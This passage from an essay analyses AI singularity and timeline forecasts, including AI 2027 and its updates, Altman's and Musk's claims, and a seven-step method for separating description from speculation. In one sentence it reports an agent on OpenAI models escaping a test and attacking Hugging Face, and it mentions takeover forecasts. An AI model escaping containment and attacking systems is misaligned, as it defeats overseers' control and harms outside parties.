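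Theodore Modis, a physicist who studies growth curves, and the technology researchers Christopher Magee and Tessaleno Devezas, in *How Many Singularities Are Near and How Will They Disrupt Human History?* (2011), have raised this problem of selection. Modis had himself collected thirteen sets of milestones for *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002). He fitted both an exponential and an S-curve to them and preferred the S-curve, on which the pace of change had already peaked. The same milestones could therefore support a forecast of either acceleration or slowdown.

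To answer the charge that he picked events to suit his theory, Kurzweil plotted fifteen lists that other people had compiled, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. They show roughly the same line. This answers the charge well but does little to address the problem of memory, because all fifteen lists come from people who live at about the same time and know far more about the last century than about the last ice age. Lists written centuries apart would be a better test. If the acceleration is real, they should all point to the same date rather than each to its own author's time.

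### "AI 2027"

The best-known recent forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), describes a scenario in which AI takes over programming and then AI research, and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. The scenario has two endings, one with a slowdown and one with a race.

The title *AI 2027* sounds more definite than its team intended. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians, the dates they thought as likely to be too early as too late, were somewhat later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by a co-author, reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved to 2028 before publication. Other team members had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. The article suggests reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that about four fifths of the possibilities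 are slower.

The argument behind the story combines forecasts of a level of capability and a rate of progress. A reader's comment on the newsletter Interconnects reconstructs its first two steps. The first is that developers are on track to build a "superhuman coder", an AI that can fully automate research engineering, in a few years. The second is that people without AI's help would then need perhaps five more years to build an AI that automates all AI research. The superhuman coder is the level, and the rate is how much faster it would make research. If it made research five times as fast, the five years would shrink to one.

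In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable quantities had progressed at about 65 percent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. They raised this to about 75 percent with later data. At 65 percent, the transition from automated programming to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of taking place within 2027. They expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which would delay superintelligence further unless AI sped up the research.

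The 65 percent figure is an average, so it may not reflect the quantity that matters most, which is how much AI speeds up research. According to the newsletter Second Thoughts, the figure mainly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction, while AI's boost to research was only 17 percent of what the story predicted. By November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI's effect on the pace of progress was five months ahead of the story. Either this effect rose very sharply in 2026 or at least one of the two estimates was badly wrong.

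### The update of 10 November 2026

The AI Futures Project, which published "AI 2027", has since moved its dates both later and earlier. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "Automated Coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI reaches this level when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

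The group then changed its method. Its model had relied on METR's time horizons, but nobody knew what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred to extrapolate how much faster AI makes programmers. They subtracted 1 from this speed-up, estimated how long the result takes to double, and continued the trend. If AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast, for example, the next two doublings make them 2 and then 3 times as fast. In August, the change of method shortened the forecasts only slightly.

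The November update shortened them a great deal. It uses two higher levels of ability:

- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).** An AI company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best researchers without AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI).** AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and could automate all white-collar work.

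All of the update's authors now think that SAR will probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately and substantially slow AI progress. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

Their most important evidence was the 1.7-fold speed-up they had derived from METR's assessment of Anthropic. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. They then estimated in several ways when SAR would arrive.

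| Method | When SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's "research taste", its judgment about what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extend the growing boost to research from each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
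| Use Davidson's simple model, assuming a software-only explosion | some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's own model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | median February 2027 |

The agreement among these results is weaker than it seems. Several methods use evidence from one company, Anthropic, so an error in its figures or in METR's reading of them would move several dates together. The February date also comes from the small share of runs that happened to be right, in a model that had mostly predicted wrongly. When Lifland and colleagues also required those runs to match an estimated speed-up of 1.2 in May, the predicted dates moved later. They published quickly, warned of possible modelling errors, and could not reach strong conclusions about why their model had failed.

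The forecast for TED-AI needs a further step, because METR's evidence bears much more directly on SAR. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR measured only progress in AI research. People who expect superintelligence much later often accept that AI will automate AI research, but think that progress in other fields will have to wait for data from outside AI research. An AI that designs excellent experiments on language models might still learn little about negotiating a treaty or running a hospital. METR's evidence should not change the minds of people who hold this view.

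In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of SAR in 2027 a little below 50 percent and would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz also separates kinds of date that people often confuse, including when AI reaches an ability, when it affects the physical world, and when human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Mowshowitz reports a forecast of the last kind from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, that AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's forecast of superintelligence by 2030 concerns when AI reaches an ability.

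Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that Sentinel, a forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. This too is a forecast of when AI will reach a level of ability, so the earlier date does not show that the group expects progress to keep speeding up.

The recent record gives some reason to take early dates seriously. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. Advances these leaders expected within six months generally took six to eighteen. Todd also underestimated progress. But an error of a few months in forecasting the next abilities of existing systems is weak evidence of how far off a forecast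 of superintelligence might be.

### What would count against the open forecasts

A single outcome may not refute a forecast that gives a probability. Suppose one forecaster gives TED-AI a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2028 and another gives it 5 percent. Its arrival by then would be ten times as likely under the first forecast as under the second, while its failure to arrive would be only 1.9 times as likely under the second as under the first. What happens by the end of 2027 could therefore strongly support the AI Futures Project's forecast but only moderately discredit it.

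| Open forecast | Level or rate | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge, by 2030 | level | no greater-than-human intelligence by the end of 2030 |
| Kurzweil, by 2029 | level | no human-level AI by the end of 2029 |
| Kurzweil, by 2045 | both | people without enhanced minds can still follow how AI redesigns itself |
| Johansen and Sornette; Roodman | rate | world output still growing at about 3 percent a year in the late 2030s |
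| Lifland and colleagues, SAR in 2027 | level | AI companies still prefer the best human researchers to AI at the start of 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues, TED-AI before 2028 | level | top experts still beat AI at many kinds of mental work |
| Lifland and colleagues, an intelligence explosion in 2027 | rate | the speed-up factor is still about 2 at the end of 2027 |
| Sentinel, about 2028 | level | no superhuman AI for several years after 2028 |

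SAR will be hard to judge because its definition depends on a choice that no company is likely to face. A company might keep its researchers for legal or safety reasons after AI had surpassed them, so headcounts alone would not be conclusive. A better sign would be whether progress slows when the researchers are away. A substantial deliberate slowdown would also leave the forecasts for 2027 untested, since Lifland and colleagues assumed there would not be one.

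## How can one tell description, projection and speculation apart?

A description states what someone has measured. A projection is a conditional forecast from stated data and a stated model. Speculation lacks the data, the model or both. "The river has risen 30 centimetres since yesterday" is a description, and "if it keeps rising this fast, the water will reach the road on Friday" is a projection. "The town is going to flood" is speculation if the speaker gives no reason, even if the town later floods.

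### Seven steps

1. Restate the claim as one about a level, a rate or a change in rate. The word "singularity" alone does not settle which. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, uses it for AI that surpasses humans, which is a level. Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, reports that technology leaders mean change too fast for people to keep up with, which compares two rates. In Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), it is the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution, which is a change in rate.

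2. Name the measure and the period compared. The Korea Daily's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants companies to share a measure called perplexity, because the usual tests no longer separate the best models. Perplexity is how uncertain a model is about the next word in a text. A perplexity of 8 is as bad as having to choose among eight equally likely words. Companies could compare their figures only if they all used the same text.

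3. Ask whether the claim reports a measurement or looks ahead. Grammar can mislead here. When Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that "superintelligence is arriving", he used the present tense for a forecast. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*, quotes his reason, that the models "are clearly going to be intelligent enough" to automate all AI research. A claim about a cause needs more than a measurement too, since someone has to work out what would have happened without the cause.

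4. If the claim looks ahead, find the model and its assumptions. The model need not be an equation. "This trend will continue" is enough, provided that the speaker says which trend and for how long.

5. Check whether the data can separate that model from its rivals, above all from steady exponential growth. If both fit equally well, the forecast of a singularity comes from the assumptions.

6. Ask what observation, by what date, would count against the claim.

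7. Note the speaker's interests. Analysts suggested to The Korea Daily that technology companies warn about the speed of AI partly to deflect criticism and to shape the coming rules. An interest is a reason to check a claim more carefully, but it doesn't make the claim false.

A claim is a description if it reports a measurement and names the measure used. If it reports a rate, it must also give the period. A claim is a projection if it is about the future or asserts a cause, and the speaker supplies data, a model and assumptions that others can examine. Anything else is speculation. A forecast that no observation could count against is also speculation, even if it comes with data and a model, because a model compatible with every outcome predicts nothing.

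Many claims mix description, projection and speculation, as in "AI improved twice as fast this year, the speed will keep doubling every year, and by 2028 nobody will be able to follow it." The first part is a description if someone measured the doubling. The second is a weak projection, because it extends a trend from a single change. The third is speculation, because nothing in the sentence connects the speed of AI progress with the limits of human understanding. Each part should be labeled separately, because the measurement at the start can make the ending sound better supported than it is.

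### Altman's "The Gentle Singularity"

In *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay published on his blog on 10 June 2025, Altman (2025) wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." The takeoff is a change in the rate of progress. He also wrote that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence, which is a level of capability.

The event horizon is harder to restate. In Yudkowsky's classification it is the limit of human foresight, but Altman can hardly mean that, since he forecasts several years of developments. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, takes it as the point at which AI begins to improve itself. The metaphor also makes the claim harder to refute, because someone who falls into a large black hole would notice nothing special on crossing its horizon. Under the metaphor, then, ordinary daily life is no evidence against humanity having crossed one. Altman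 remarks that things are much less weird than one would expect.

The opening of the essay gives no measure of progress and no earlier period for comparison. Altman later says that scientists report being two or three times as productive as they were before AI. This describes what people say about their work, not the rate of AI progress, and self-reports of this kind have proved unreliable.

*Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* summarises Altman's rough model as a loop in which AI improves research, which leads to better AI and robots, which build the infrastructure for still more powerful AI. The model includes no numbers, so nobody can use it to calculate whether the loop would accelerate progress or fade.

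Nobody could have distinguished a takeoff from steady growth using the data available in June 2025. The length of tasks that AI could complete had been doubling faster since about 2024, but AI can hardly have been the main cause. The speed-up that METR later measured at Anthropic began months after Altman's essay appeared. Altman may have noticed something real inside OpenAI, and later evidence may support him, but he was not describing a measurement that others could check.

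Parts of Altman's essay are easy to test. He expected 2026 to bring systems that could work out novel insights, and it did. He thought 2027 might bring robots able to do tasks in the physical world. Both predictions were speculation when he wrote them, because he gave no model for either date. His claim that humanity has passed the event horizon is harder to test, because it is hard to think of an observation that would disprove it. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that if the change is gradual and life still seems normal, people can treat each new AI ability as another sign that the singularity has arrived.

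In July 2026, thirteen months after the essay, Altman said that "this is the moment", shortly after an agent running on OpenAI models escaped from a test and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group disagreed. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that in a singularity AI would also set its own goals and be able to sustain itself, whereas this agent was pursuing a task people had assigned, and OpenAI could shut it down. Both men knew the same facts about the incident but disagreed about what would count as a singularity, so more evidence about the incident could not settle their disagreement.

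Altman has an interest in how his forecast is received, because he runs a company that needs investors to believe its technology will be enormously powerful and the public to believe it will be safe. The phrase "gentle singularity" suits both audiences. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Mowshowitz objects that Altman's essay tries to convince readers that everything will be fine. The claim about the takeoff remains speculation with a plausible mechanism.

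### Musk's posts of 22 November 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Two days later Elon Musk wrote on X: "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity." The Dutch site GeenStijl's *Super Intelligence in het StamCafé* reproduces the post. Musk also welcomed people to the singularity because of version 15 of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance software, according to *Welcome to the Singularity* (srmanuel, 2026), a forum repost of a Ticker News report.

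Both posts treat a level of capability as if it were a singularity. They also rest on different measures, a proof in mathematics and the safety of a car. Neither measure comes close to covering nearly all mental work, the usual standard for superintelligence. Musk seems to use a looser standard, which a system can meet by outperforming people at one task, as a pocket calculator does at arithmetic. In another post, which 凤凰网's *特斯拉FSD V15首批推送* (2026) quotes in Chinese, he said that FSD deserved the name "superintelligence" because it drove better than human intelligence could.

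Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the communities behind the proof-checking language Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, verified a proof of the hypothesis. "AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis" is therefore a description.

The figure for FSD is much weaker. Tesla says that the new version, which still requires human supervision, improves the rate of critical interventions, when a person has to take over, by 25 times. *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company has not published the rate itself, and cites an outside estimate of about 50,000 miles between interventions. A 25-fold improvement would then mean that the old version averaged about 2,000. To confirm the new figure with 95 percent confidence, testers would have to drive about 150,000 miles without a critical intervention,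 and more if any occurred. They still would not know whether the car was safer than a human driver, because they would have measured interventions and not accidents.

Musk gives no model that leads from either achievement to a singularity. Steady exponential progress would also eventually produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a better driving system. One milestone, or two on unrelated scales, are not enough to tell steady progress from acceleration.

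Musk's earlier statements do not suggest a fixed test either. Fortune (2026) reports that in early 2026 he saw "the very early stages of the singularity" in Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. In July he replied "We are in the Singularity" to a post about recent advances, including the attack on Hugging Face. In November a proof and a car prompted the claim. No single measure connects these events, and Musk has not named an observation that would make him withdraw the claim.

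Elon Musk has made forecasts that people can check. In April 2024 he predicted that AI would be smarter than humans by the next year (Morris, 2024, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*). In January 2026 he predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2026 or, at the latest, 2027 (The Star, 2026, *Elon Musk says ‘singularity’ is here*), so by his own account the first forecast had failed.

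Musk's company Tesla sells FSD, and his company SpaceX develops its own AI. He also earns money from the success of Anthropic, a competitor, which agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* (2026). Anthropic also had reason to welcome the attention, because its shares had begun trading the day before Alpöge's announcement. Alpöge conceded that the timing was terrible, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应“黎曼猜想”或被AI攻克* (2026). These interests matter less for the theorem than for Tesla's unpublished rate, because a Lean proof is correct or incorrect whatever anyone earns from it.

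Musk's posts therefore combine one good description with speculation that does not follow from it.

### Bauschard's "description of the present"

In *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, Bauschard (2026) makes a more careful case, arguing mainly that AI now produces new knowledge, that some of this knowledge helps to build better AI, and that "that loop is what the word Singularity was always about". The subtitle of the essay, published on 28 November, says that the month's events look "less like a forecast and more like a description of the present".

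The claim that AI has produced new knowledge is about its level of ability, and Bauschard has good evidence for it. The essay lists the Riemann proof, rival proofs by Anthropic and OpenAI of a 47-year-old conjecture in complexity theory, a physicist's proposal about quantum gravity, and a historian's use of GPT-6 Astra to name the likely artist of an anonymous sketchbook from 1808. A proof that no person had found counts heavily against critics' earlier claim that AI could only remix what people already knew.

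The claim that AI helps to build better AI is also a description, and companies' own records support it. But the singularity requires a change in the rate of progress, and if this feedback loop is too weak, it fades without producing one. Bauschard does not estimate the loop's strength, but Cunningham and colleagues did and concluded that it was still too weak to sustain itself.

The closest the essay comes to giving a rate is a three-month gap between two results. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had improved a decades-old bound related to the Riemann hypothesis, and the full proof came in November. Bauschard calls this gap "the real headline". It is striking, but one gap can't show a change in rate, which would take at least two gaps between comparable results.

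A cluster of discoveries can also appear without any acceleration. A steadily improving AI may become able to solve several famous problems of similar difficulty at about the same time, just as test scores climb fastest when an AI reaches the difficulty level of most of the tasks. Publication dates can also bunch together. The two companies posted their rival proofs five hours apart, probably more because they were competing than because of the pace of research.

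The list also counts some evidence twice. One of its five events is Wang's essay on superintelligence, which Wang wrote in reaction to the Riemann proof. Bauschard later cites a rumour that some laboratory can factor large numbers quickly, and takes the attention it received as a sign of how much has changed. That attention shows that experts' expectations have changed, but it isn't evidence that such an algorithm exists.

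The Riemann proof does bear on the loss of human foresight. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that people had named this problem for decades as a warning sign of dangerously capable AI, so nobody could have picked it afterwards to suit the argument. He adds that a week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a solution in 2035. *What the Singularity Actually Means* (Magnus 2026), an essay that an AI wrote from a human's outline, argues that people can recognise the limit of prediction only after they have passed it. That seems too pessimistic. If forecasters recorded how far their dates for AI milestones missed each year, growing errors would be a warning. The nine-year error on the Riemann proof is a first data point, but it could also be an ordinary mistake about one unusual problem.

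Bauschard says that several of the results might not hold up and that the argument rests on the pattern. Correcting one result therefore wouldn't refute the argument, but a reader needs to know how many failures would. A fairer test would be to list open problems now, weight them by difficulty, and check whether AI solves them at a rising rate through 2027. Bauschard writes a newsletter and promotes a podcast about AI in education, so dramatic news may bring in an audience, but Bauschard has less at stake than Altman or Musk.

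The essay describes what AI can do and speculates about where the loop leads. It would become a projection if it estimated the loop's strength and stated the assumptions behind that estimate.

### Verdicts on six other claims

| Claim | About | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Good: an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow the first ultraintelligent machine | change in rate | speculation: a mechanism, with no data on how hard each better machine is to design |
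| Kurzweil: the singularity by 2045 | level and rate | projection for computing power per dollar, speculation for its effect on human life |
| METR: Anthropic's index is rising 1.9 times as fast as before | change in rate | description, though the number depends on the scale |
| METR: AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration | cause | speculation on the public evidence, though well informed |
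| Chan and his colleagues: tenfold speed about 17 months after full automation | change in rate | projection, if their exponents hold |
| AI Futures Project: AI that can replace the best researchers probably arrives in 2027 | level | projection, with much of the data from one company |

The 80 percent figure doesn't count as a projection because a label has to reflect what readers can examine, and Anthropic removed most of the support for the figure. It could become a projection if Anthropic published the missing parts.

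### "Exponentials always level off"

Sceptics can make the same mistakes. When they say "exponentials always level off", they are claiming that the rate of growth falls, without specifying a measure or a period. This is roughly true of past growth in physical quantities, such as the number of bacteria in a dish, and in a finite world it must eventually be true of computer chips. But people usually mean that AI progress will slow down soon, which is a forecast.

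In an S-curve model, growth slows as a quantity approaches a ceiling, so the projection depends on how high the ceiling is assumed to be. Someone who can measure the growth rate to within 10 percent will notice no slowdown until the quantity reaches about a tenth of its ceiling. If they see no slowdown, the ceiling is at least about ten times the present level, but it could be a million times that level. For a quantity that originally doubled every 4.5 months, the growth rate would fall to half the original about 14 months after the slowdown became visible.

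The saying also has no date, so no amount of further growth could count against it. As a forecast about AI, it is speculation. Someone who said the same about Moore's law in 1975 would have been right eventually, but would have misled people for decades. A testable version would be that the best models will gain fewer than 15 points on Anthropic's capability index during 2027. Sceptics have interests too. A critic who has spent years calling AI overrated has a reputation to defend, and a company that has fallen behind would benefit if its rivals stalled.

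A sceptical date without a model is also speculation. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* cites scientists who suggest that superintelligence could take decades and still depends on hypothetical breakthroughs. Nobody can know that these breakthroughs will take decades without knowing what they are. To turn this into a projection, someone would have to name the missing abilities and estimate how often researchers have filled such gaps before. The error over the Riemann hypothesis shows that a late date can be as badly wrong as an early one.

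### Acting on speculation

Speculation can justify a precaution if the possible loss is large and the precaution requires few resources. People insure their houses, for example, without a model of how a fire would start.

When nobody can estimate the probability of a disaster well, it helps to calculate how high it would have to be to justify a precaution. Suppose a disaster would cost $10 billion and a precaution would prevent half of the damage. If the precaution costs $1 million, it is worth buying when the chance of disaster is above 0.02 percent. If it costs $1 billion, the chance has to be above 20 percent. A sceptic may reasonably doubt that the probability is as high as 20 percent, but would need strong evidence to be sure that it is below 0.02 percent.

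Two American proposals need different strengths of argument to justify them. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) describes a bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, that would require developers to maintain a way to suspend or shut down their systems in an emergency. That would also be useful after an ordinary malfunction, so speculation about a singularity may be reason enough to support it. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. This would sacrifice far more, including any medicines and discoveries it delayed, so supporters need a stronger argument that the danger is likely or that the harm would be extreme and permanent.

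Waiting for that argument is also risky, because if acceleration becomes measurable only late, a government that acts only on descriptions may miss the best opportunity to act. Yudkowsky compares the Riemann proof to a private company's announcement that it has made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 percent. Such uranium is not weapons-grade, but the same process might enrich it further. His claim that the methods behind the proof will generalise to building better AI is speculation, since he gives no measure of how well they transfer, but it is still a good reason to measure the transfer soon.

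Arguments from high stakes have a limit, because anyone can imagine a disaster large enough to justify almost any expense. A precaution can also be imagined to cause a disaster, for example if a ban left the technology to the least careful developers. Both kinds of story should go through the same seven steps. A larger possible loss makes a precaution more valuable, but it does not make the loss more likely or turn a guess into a projection.

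A plan that rests on speculation should therefore stay labeled as speculation, and the label should include what evidence is missing, why the precaution is still justified, and when the plan will be reviewed. For a rule on emergency shutdowns, the label might read: "This is speculation. The feedback loop exists, but nobody has measured whether it can sustain itself. The rule imposes little burden and is useful in other emergencies. It is due for review when the next independent measurement of AI progress appears, or within a year."
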